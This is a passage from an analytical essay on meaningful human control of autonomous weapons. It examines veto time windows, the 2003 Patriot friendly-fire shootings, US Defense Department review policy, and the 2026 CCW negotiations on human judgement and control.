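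The argument also depends on the assumption that a person is a useful last safeguard. Software follows its instructions even in situations its designers never imagined, but a person may notice that the result makes no sense. Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles was absurd and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

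Defenders of the minimal reading conclude that a supervisor with a veto is the most control that a fast defensive weapon allows, and that it is enough. But the premise about speed weakens the premise about the last safeguard, because a faster attack strengthens the case for letting the weapon fire by itself and also leaves the supervisor less able to stop its mistakes. Petrov was deciding what to report, not trying to veto a shot within seconds. The premise about speed also doesn't cover a munition that searches for hours for a target that isn't attacking anyone, because that munition could usually wait for a person to decide.

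### How long a veto takes

An overseer has to notice the intended engagement, understand it, decide and stop the weapon. She has control only if these steps together take less time than the veto window:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < veto window

These numbers are illustrative. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar at 6 kilometres reaches the ship after 20 seconds. The sailor has less time than that to veto the gun's response, because the gun has to classify the missile first and open fire before it arrives. If classification takes 3 seconds and the gun fires when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, he has 12 seconds. If he takes 2 seconds to notice, 5 to understand, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button, he finishes after 11 seconds, with 1 second left.

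If the missile flies twice as fast, he has 4.5 seconds under the same assumptions, and the gun fires while he is still working out what he is looking at. The radar would have to detect the missile almost 10 kilometres away to give him 11 seconds again.

Engineers can lengthen the window with better sensors and shorten the steps with better displays. They can also allow a later veto. For example, a Patriot crew can abort a missile after launch, so its window includes part of the flight. Understanding takes the sailor the longest, which makes it the tempting step to skip, but a sailor who skips it can only veto at random.

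### One person and several weapons

An overseer who watches several weapons has less time for each. Her workload is:

workload = number of weapons × time per review ÷ interval between engagements of each weapon

Suppose she supervises ten drones, each drone starts an engagement every 300 seconds, and each review takes 40 seconds. Her workload is 10 × 40 ÷ 300 = 1.33, so she would need 80 minutes to review an hour's engagements, and at least a quarter of them would go ahead unreviewed. With seven drones, her workload is 0.93, which looks just about manageable.

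The workload is manageable only if the engagements don't overlap. If they start at random and each veto window is just long enough for one review, any engagement that starts while she is busy goes ahead without her. The share that does so is roughly workload ÷ (1 + workload), which is 48 percent for seven drones and still 29 percent for three. If the drones needed her approval, they would have to wait, and some would miss their targets. Because they attack unless she vetoes, her overload leads to unsupervised strikes instead of delays.

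### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Sharkey treats both Patriot shootings in Iraq as failures of a rushed veto, but only one of them fits that description.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which the minimal reading allows.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar identified an object flying straight at them as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. They fired, hitting the Tornado and killing both airmen. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot.

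Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, gives about one minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event, but the minute is probably the better estimate, because the British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

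The British inquiry found many causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

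This crew had more control than the minimal reading requires, since the weapon would not have fired without their approval. By the British estimate, they also had some time, but they had little to check the symbol against except the system that had produced it. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

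After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered the launchers into standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot, though the system could stay in automatic mode. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war, on an incident on 2 April. Two American F/A-18 fighters were returning from a mission over Baghdad when a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The command centre overseeing the battery also marked the track as a missile, and seconds later a second battery did the same. All three reports were wrong, but each made the others seem more credible.

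The accounts differ on what came next. According to Central Command's summary, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered the launchers to "ready". He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the fighters. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, adds that an early-warning aircraft had already identified the fighters as friendly. The Patriot operator had not been following that information and did not examine the track before giving the order.

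If Hawley is right, only the commanders' extra safeguard, the standby setting, kept the battery from firing, and the officer removed it without realising that the battery would then fire. He could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an army board recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley considers this unfair because he doubts that the crew knew what they had shot at. Central Command saw no grounds for disciplinary action.

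Defenders of supervision can point out that the Patriot's overall record was good. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft, which made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so this happened on roughly one sortie in 20,000.

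With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even very good software can produce a lot of false alarms. If the Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, its crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. The board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

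But stricter control had a drawback. After the second shooting, the air force required the batteries to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the change.

### What Hawley learned about supervision and training

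Hawley was not surprised by the shootings. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a false alarm seemed a small risk compared with a missed warhead. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft that are harder to tell apart. When the army introduced it in 1984, official guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles, and the apparent success made the army overconfident. Hawley warned about the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the army then cut training and put less experienced people at the consoles.

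Hawley's main lesson is that people are bad at watching a machine, which is a different job from operating it. The general who asked for his study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely intervene lose their feel for the system, notice problems later and take longer to regain control. Designers had also left operators the tasks the computer couldn't handle, such as correcting its classification errors, without testing whether people could do them.

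Training made this worse. Crews were drilled in fixed routines and certified once they could perform them, so they had little practice with confusing cases. Hawley came to believe that an automated system with a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". In his view, adding a badly trained supervisor doesn't move a weapon from out of the loop to on the loop, even if the abort switch works perfectly.

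The army taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added oversight to the chain of command. It also tried a larger command post, because a two-person crew in a van no longer seemed enough. Yet during tests of new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team saw friendly-fire errors like those of 2003. In 2017, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

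Hawley has a stake in this account because he had warned the army and it had ignored him. But the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and better training, and later tests support the same conclusion. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would be. His broadest claim, that it is unreasonable in many respects to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system, is harder to establish. The Patriot case supports it for a crowded and ambiguous sky, but is weaker evidence about a gun with a narrower task.

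The Phalanx has such a job, though its crew controls it mainly by deciding whether to switch it on. The veto can also easily fail. The Strategist notes that the people monitoring such a gun may be distracted, overwhelmed with data or killed at their posts, and in each case the gun keeps firing. Civilians can also be present where air defences operate. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot shootings alongside the destruction of Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

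### Lost links and swarms

A veto over a distant weapon depends on a communications link. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that tunnels, buildings and enemy jamming can break this link. That is dangerous under the minimal reading, which treats silence as consent, because an overseer who is cut off can't stop the weapon, and it proceeds as if they had approved.

Designers can solve this part of the problem by having the overseer's station send the weapon a regular signal confirming the link. If the weapon stops attacking after ten seconds without the signal, it can't start an attack more than ten seconds after she loses contact. The old Department of Defense directive had a related rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles were not to select targets after communications failed unless an operator had already selected them.

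The drawback is that an enemy can then disarm the weapon by jamming it. An armed force that expects jamming will want the weapon to carry on alone, but then nobody can stop it. Someone who holds the minimal reading can't consistently accept this. They could adopt Wood's view that limits set before launch are enough, but they would then have to give up the claim that the power to stop the weapon makes the control meaningful.

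Even if the link works perfectly, an overseer can't keep up with a swarm of fifty drones by reviewing them one at a time, so she needs a command that halts all of them. But she may hesitate to use it when only one attack looks doubtful, because it would also call off the forty-nine sound ones.

Hesitation also leads to more damage with a swarm. Scharre measures a weapon's risk by the damage it could do before someone corrects it, and he warns that weapons of the same type may all fail at once. Suppose fifty drones share a fault, each attacks once every five minutes, and the overseer needs a minute to notice and stop them. On average, they carry out ten attacks in that minute, while a single drone with the same fault would have about a one-in-five chance of carrying out one.

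### Weapons that switch themselves off

Designers can make a weapon stop by itself in case a person is unable to stop it. For example, a timer can deactivate a munition after half an hour, or the munition can destroy itself when it leaves the search area. Mines already use such mechanisms, and the text under discussion in Geneva has a clause on deactivation.

A timer keeps working when the enemy jams the link, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. It also limits how outdated the crew's knowledge can become. In the remote area with one civilian arrival every ten hours, a thirty-minute limit cuts the chance of an arrival from about 45 percent over six hours to 5 percent. But a timer can't replace the overseer's judgement, so a munition with a thirty-minute limit can still hit an ambulance that arrives after ten minutes.

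Van Diggelen and colleagues would call setting the timer prior control. They recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand, when people have time to think, and keeping real-time control for late changes. On that view, self-deactivation is a good backup for a supervisor but cannot adequately replace one.

The mechanism can also do harm or fail. A munition that destroys itself may injure people nearby, and one that only deactivates leaves explosives on the ground. If one mechanism in a hundred fails, a force that launches a thousand munitions leaves ten of them armed.

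### Objections and replies

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that on-the-loop oversight fails in realistic conditions because automation bias, short decision windows and the mismatch in speed between machines and people together turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Defenders of the minimal reading can reply that this depends on the conditions, and that a state could set a minimum veto window and a maximum number of weapons per person. This is a good reply for slow weapons. But the minimal reading is attractive because of fast missile defence, and there a strict minimum window would rule out many of the weapons its defenders want to keep.

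They can also reply that a late veto is still useful. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. An overseer who misses the first mistake may still prevent the second. This seems right, and it is a reason to put a stop button on almost any weapon. But it shows only that the button can limit damage, not that the overseer controls each attack.

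Another objection is that the human safeguard is unreliable. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and the attack killed one girl and wounded four. But defenders of the minimal reading only need people to catch some of the machine's mistakes without stopping too many correct engagements. Petrov caught one, but the Patriot crews didn't, partly because most of what they knew came from the machine they were supposed to check.

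The minimal reading can also produce the scapegoats that Crootof and Devitt describe. The officer near Karbala almost got a reprimand for failing to use a veto during a confusing engagement. Investigators might avoid this by checking how much time and information the overseer had before they blame anyone, but they can do so only if someone has recorded what was on the screen and when.

Like Ekelhof, CNA objects to focusing on the final decision, and the Patriot shows how many earlier chances to prevent a mistake that focus leaves out. In the Karbala case, planners chose where to put the batteries and did not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Trainers did not emphasise comparing the Patriot's tracks with other sources, and crews did not discuss the engagement with higher headquarters, which may have known more. A safe corridor would probably have done more to protect Lieutenant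 White than an operator who could abort faster, though a defender of the minimal reading can say that other rules cover those earlier decisions.

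## The maximal reading: informed approval by several disciplines

On the maximal reading, people have meaningful control over a weapon only if informed people from several disciplines approve the use of force before the weapon applies it. The approvers must bring different kinds of knowledge and be free to refuse.

Nobody in the debate seems to defend all four parts of the maximal reading together, so it combines arguments from different sources. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) makes the moral case for leaving the decision to a person, arguing that using force takes "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. Roff and Moyes want that person to understand what they are approving, and so does ICRAC. Devitt adds that the person should be free to refuse. The demand for several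 disciplines comes less from theorists of human control than from armed forces, which already use staff from different disciplines to plan attacks and review weapons.

Taken literally, these demands do not include the power to stop a weapon. Five specialists could approve a munition that nobody can stop, and it would satisfy the maximal reading but fail the minimal one. Most people who favor the maximal reading would presumably want the power to stop the weapon too.

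### The conditions that ICRAC called a minimum

In May 2014, Denise Garcia delivered a statement for ICRAC (2014) at the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. It set out three "minimum necessary conditions" for meaningful control:

- A commander or operator is fully aware of the target area and its context, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning stage.
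- That person takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target, the need to attack it and the harm that may follow, including accidental harm.
- There is a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Only the condition about aborting resembles the minimal reading. A sailor with 12 seconds may be able to stop his gun, but he can't deliberate about whether the attack is necessary. ICRAC's "minimum" is therefore much stricter than the minimal reading. Sharkey later built the same conditions into level 1 of his scale. Although he called that level the ideal, he still lists the conditions as necessary in his guidelines, and in 2019 Peter Asaro repeated them on ICRAC's behalf for "each and every attack".

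ICRAC's 2014 statement also said that missile-defence guns like the Phalanx may be acceptable when they defend against military objects, because they work in uncluttered surroundings under constant human monitoring. ICRAC avoided a contradiction by classing these guns as not fully autonomous, on the grounds that they only repeat a small set of programmed actions. But the description of autonomous weapons that experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026 probably covers the Phalanx. If it does, ICRAC's conditions can't be a minimum for every autonomous weapon.

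The conditions also mention only one commander or operator, so a single well-informed officer could meet all of them. The maximal reading adds that one person rarely knows enough.

### What each person contributes

Suppose a commander wants to send loitering munitions against enemy air-defence radars on a coast, close to a fishing harbour.

The intelligence analyst knows where the radars were, how old the evidence is and what else is nearby, in this case the trawlers that fill the harbour at dusk. The engineer or tester knows how the munition recognises a target and when it makes mistakes. In trials, it sometimes mistook a ship's navigation radar for a military one. The specialist in weapon effects estimates what the warhead will do to the target and its surroundings, including whether fragments would reach the quay. The legal adviser works out which objects the commander may attack and which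 precautions the law requires. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to make such advisers available to commanders when necessary.

The commander knows what the attack is for and what else could achieve the same result. She also has to weigh the military advantage against the danger to civilians. ICRAC thinks this takes the reasoning of an experienced commander and that nobody can reduce it to a calculation.

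The engineer's warning sounds minor until the analyst mentions the trawlers, which the analyst has little reason to do unless someone asks what else carries a radar. Together, the two facts are a good reason to launch at noon or to move the search area inland. A similar conversation with someone who knew how broad the computer's criteria were could have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Whether real groups catch more errors than individuals is an empirical question.

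The meaning of "free to refuse" is less clear for a team. In most armed forces, the specialists advise and the commander decides, so their knowledge only helps if she listens. Giving each specialist a veto would make the process very cautious. If five specialists each independently refused 5 percent of sound attacks, together they would block about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). One compromise would let any specialist send a disputed attack to a more senior commander.

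### Approving a weapon, a mission or an attack

People can approve a type of weapon, a mission or a single attack, and they know different things at each stage.

| What people approve | Existing procedure | What they can judge | What they can't know yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of weapon | Weapons review, plus the senior review in the United States | Whether people can use it lawfully and whether it works as intended | Where and against what someone will use it |
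| A mission | Operational planning, with limits on area, time and targets | Whether the weapon suits this place and purpose | Which objects it will find |
| A single attack | Planned targeting with legal advice | Whether this target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable | What will change before the strike |

The weapons review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Department of Defense also requires legal reviews of weapons.

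Passing such a review doesn't show that a weapon is under human control. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff explains that the legal review checks whether people can use the weapon in accordance with IHL, while meaningful human control is a wider set of processes and rules that apply before, during and after a war. She also denies that meaningful human control ever meant physical control over each shot. ICRAC worries instead that autonomous weapons behave so unpredictably in unforeseen circumstances that reviewing them is "extremely difficult or even impossible". That seems too pessimistic about a weapon with a narrow task in a limited area, but it is more convincing for one that will operate in places unlike any where engineers tested it.

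Planned targeting comes closest to the maximal reading. For a known building, staff gather evidence about its use, check it against a list of protected sites, estimate the damage to civilians, choose a weapon, consult a legal adviser and bring the result to a commander. In American practice, a more senior commander usually decides when the estimate of civilian harm is higher. People from several disciplines approve a particular target before the attack, as in the F-16 mission that Ekelhof described.

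But the procedure has gaps. Engineers and testers do most of their work while the weapon is under development and seldom help plan an attack. When a target appears unexpectedly, the staff have to complete the same steps in minutes. And they can't examine a target that an autonomous weapon has yet to find. Procedures for attacks that a program recommends are also immature. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional development, offers units five draft procedures because formal doctrine doesn't yet include them. The officer with the list of two hundred buildings may therefore have a legal adviser nearby but no settled rule about when to consult one.

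### The US standard of "appropriate" judgment

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current public version of a directive first issued in 2012, keeps the original standard that a weapon's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

American officials prefer "judgment" to "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation in Geneva, which argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. A supporter of the maximal reading would share this objection. But the delegation concluded that people can exercise their judgment through automation, when they design a weapon and decide to use it, without approving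 each attack.

Roff thinks "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" amount to the same thing, because both leave the legal duties with people. That may be true, but "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgment is enough, and the directive does not require a person in the loop. Under the directive, an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator names only a category, such as a model of tank, a weapon that searches for that model selects the target itself and is autonomous.

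### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need special approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research and engineering is the third to sign before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment is the third before fielding.

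Before development, they must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must be designed to finish engagements within the time and area its users intend or, if it cannot, to stop or request operator input. The officials also check the safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing and for meeting the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

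Fielding a weapon requires more than plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere with it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and users must have adequate training on its limits. Someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. The lawyers must have finished their review. If the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

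A working group supports the three officials. Its members represent the offices for policy, research and acquisition, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and several parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. This is probably the clearest case of approval by several disciplines in public American policy on these weapons. But the members must all be government employees or serving military personnel, and they consider types of weapon rather than individual attacks.

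Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised weapons for local defence, semi-autonomous weapons, and weapons such as jammers that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. Of the three running examples, the Phalanx would be exempt, while a new loitering munition that finds its own radars would need the signatures. The program that lists two hundred buildings would probably fall outside the directive because it isn't a weapon system, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the officer with the list has the least real control of the three.

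### Waivers and the revision ordered in 2026

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The public knows little about how the review works in practice and can't tell whether the officials ever refuse approval. In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted an official statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. This meant that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or every weapon that did had received a waiver. Later official statements were vaguer, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as largely unforthcoming.

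On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the department must then review it every year to keep pace with AI. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

A week after the order, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could weaken testing and review and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Two other senators, Coons and Reed (2026), introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. A later secretary could not then drop them just by signing a new directive.

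The U.S. Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding all the department's uncrewed and autonomous systems. (Department of War is the Department of Defense's newer secondary name.) The manager reports directly to the deputy secretary, who has the power under the 2023 directive to waive the review.

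### Why approve beforehand?

The main legal argument is that the rules on attacks require judgments about particular circumstances. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that these are value judgments that people must make, and that numbers or technical indicators can't replace them. Whether ten expected civilian deaths are excessive depends on what the attack would achieve that day. If a person has to make that judgment, they must do so while they can still choose not to attack.

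In practice, approval beforehand also gives people more time and more options than a veto does. A team that meets the day before an attack can send someone to look at a building again, pick a smaller bomb or wait until a street is empty, whereas a sailor with a veto can only stop the gun or let it fire.

Human Rights Watch's moral argument is harder to assess. The group argues that the decision to use force should belong to someone who can reason about the value of human life. People who accept this will want human approval even if a machine makes fewer mistakes, while people who care only about the number of casualties will want it only if it reduces them. The argument supports requiring a human decision but doesn't show that five people must make it, so the case for several disciplines still depends on what a specialist from each one knows.

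### Speed

A team of specialists cannot meet in the 12 seconds the sailor has. Supporters of the maximal reading can exempt missile defence, as ICRAC did in effect, or let the team approve the mission instead of each shot. Approving the mission seems better, because the specialists can then decide where and against what kind of threat the crew may switch the gun on. But nobody would then approve the individual engagements, so this is no longer the standard ICRAC demanded for "each and every attack".

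The Pentagon has recently made a different complaint about speed, that paperwork takes months. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes a memo of 28 September that tells officials to treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone systems as operational risks. A corrected version followed on 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the department's counter-drone work.

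Delay can get people killed when drones are flying over a base, and some hold-ups, such as getting permission to use radio frequencies, have little to do with judging an attack. But if officials have to report refusals, and not approvals, as risks, they have a reason to approve. That undermines their freedom to refuse, even if every specialist still takes part in the decision. The memo keeps legal reviews, but they now reach the department's top lawyers through the legal adviser of the same task force that collects the reports of delay.

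### Too few specialists

If a team of five spent half an hour on each of the two hundred buildings, it would need 100 hours, or ten days of ten hours each. Finishing in one such day would take ten teams, or fifty specialists. If one team spent two minutes on each building, it could finish in under seven hours, but it could hardly deliberate about any of them.

The full team could review only the difficult cases. If only forty of the buildings stand near civilians, one team needs 20 hours. But somebody has to sort the list first, and if the sorting relies on the same data that produced the recommendations, a school that the program has labelled a warehouse will be classed as easy. Reviewing a random sample of the easy cases would catch some of these errors with little extra work.

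A shortage can also result from an armed force's choices. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare has any staff dedicated to analysing and reducing civilian harm. A government that buys thousands of munitions but hires no such analysts can't reasonably call the shortage unavoidable.

### Less careful enemies

A side that waits for five approvals may lose to one that launches at once. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s bet on autonomous warfare* reports that the United States declined to support a resolution on autonomous weapons, citing the need to keep a technological lead over China and Russia.

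ICRAC replied in 2014 that such advantages don't last. Other states soon get the same weapons and then build others to counter them, and nobody can predict how the different programs will interact. This is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, but a weaker one for restraint by a single state, because a temporary advantage can still decide a war.

Gallego offers a reason that holds even for a state acting alone. The United States depends on allies for bases and for permission to fly over their territory, and it could lose both after a bad accident. An enemy might therefore trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or local civilians. Testing for that kind of manipulation is part of fighting well. This reply supports careful approval of weapons and missions more than it supports requiring five signatures for every strike.

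### What approving a type leaves open

A weapon can pass every review and still be a bad choice for a particular attack. Suppose the munition from the coastal example attacks 95 percent of the military radars it encounters in tests and wrongly attacks 1 percent of the civilian ones. On a stretch of coast with ten of each, a force with enough munitions should expect to hit 9.5 military radars and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1 percent of its strikes would be mistakes. In a busy harbour with two military radars and two hundred civilian ones, a force using the same munition should expect to hit 1.9 military radars and 2 civilian ones, so more than half of its strikes would be mistakes.

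The senior review partly addresses this problem because it covers a weapon's intended surroundings, and a substantial change requires a new review. But "coastal areas" might describe both places. To tell them apart, people have to combine the engineer's error rate with the analyst's count of trawlers, which they can only do when planning a mission.

Even a careful mission team would have approved the mission without approving an attack on any particular radar. If the maximal reading requires approval of each attack, it rules out munitions that find their own targets without a link to an operator. If approval of the mission is enough, the reading permits some of these munitions and is close to Wood's defence of control before launch, except that more people must agree.

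## What governments have agreed about human control

Governments have adopted neither reading of meaningful human control. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group worked on a list of elements that a future agreement on autonomous weapons could contain, and in September 2026 it adopted a version by consensus. That version affirms that people must exercise control and judgement, but it leaves states a lot of room to decide how. In November, the CCW's 128 member states agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

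By then the main formula no longer included the word "meaningful". The December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 1 September 2026, Belgium reminded the group that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise for the many states, including Belgium, that had first asked for meaningful human control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of that day's debate.

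### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) collected its provisional agreements in a document that the chair kept revising. The *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as necessary to keep a weapon's use and effects within international law. It then lists five measures through which states "should" ensure such judgement and control.

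One is a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly those raised by how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and gives due regard to ethics. This leans towards the maximal reading because it requires somebody to reason about the use of force, which a stop button doesn't. But one person could make the whole assessment, and the draft doesn't specify whether that person must assess each strike or only the mission. In the coastal example, a legal adviser could make the assessment without hearing about the trawlers.

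Another measure is that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. This also supports the maximal reading because it makes knowledge part of control. Elsewhere the draft goes further and prohibits using weapons whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. But users can do all of this before launch, and nobody has to watch the weapon afterwards.

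The limit on engagements reduces the number of mistaken strikes that are likely before a person can look at the results. Suppose that forty munitions share a target profile that is wrong about three matches in ten in a particular valley. If all forty strike, an average of twelve strikes will be mistakes. If the force may carry out only five strikes before a person reauthorises the mission, the average is 1.5 mistakes before that decision.

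Under the draft, the weapon must also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This rule protects what people approved beforehand, so it matters most to the maximal reading and to Wood's defence of control before launch. For example, a munition that found a promising target just outside its search area could not extend the area on its own. The word "significantly" leaves room for argument about small changes, such as the ambulance's 7 percent detour when the limit was 5 percent.

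Under the draft measure closest to the minimal reading, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition that switches itself off after thirty minutes would satisfy this measure even if nobody could stop it during that time. The draft therefore doesn't require even the control described in the minimal reading.

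The last measure would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. This indirectly supports both readings of human control, because people would have to know less and intervene less often. If a munition were allowed to attack only warships in a closed stretch of sea, the people approving the mission could foresee most of what it would hit, and a supervisor would face few doubtful cases.

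A loitering munition with no link to its operators could meet all five measures. The draft is therefore closest to the Dutch idea of a wider loop, with better safeguards. It also doesn't require approval by several disciplines. Other paragraphs do recommend legal reviews, realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces and steps against automation bias, and a state would need lawyers, engineers and instructors to carry these out. The draft doesn't cover the case of the officer with the list of two hundred buildings, because her program only recommends targets and so doesn't fit the draft's description of an autonomous weapon.

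### Who or what exercises control?

In the final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, much of the argument was about word order. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement".

Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan objected that if "human" describes only the judgement, a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself. In a statement from the same day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise asked for "human" to be linked to both words.

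That afternoon, Finland gave an example of what worried Pakistan. It argued that every weapon has a point of no return for its human operators, and that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort the attack after that point. Such an abort function could save lives, and there is no reason to leave it out of a weapon that has room for it. But it is a feature of the machine, so counting it as human control would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

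### Is a judgement before launch enough?

A more important disagreement was about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's proposal of 1 September, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Ireland's version would also require them to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation.

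Ireland's addition nearly combines the minimal reading with a duty to think. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably can't intervene meaningfully. Sri Lanka, by contrast, called the word "indirectly" a legal loophole that would let control shrink to programming before the mission, though it accepted that real operations would need some practical compromise.

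Norway offered the most useful answer to Singapore. The law requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, so a judgement made before launch is not always enough. In Norway's view, people don't need to control the weapon continuously, but whenever the law requires a new judgement, they must be able to apply it to the weapon then. This standard would allow a thirty-second flight over open sea, but would count heavily against a six-hour search near a road by a weapon with no communications link. States would still disagree about when circumstances have changed enough to require a new judgement, and a force without a link may never learn that circumstances have changed.

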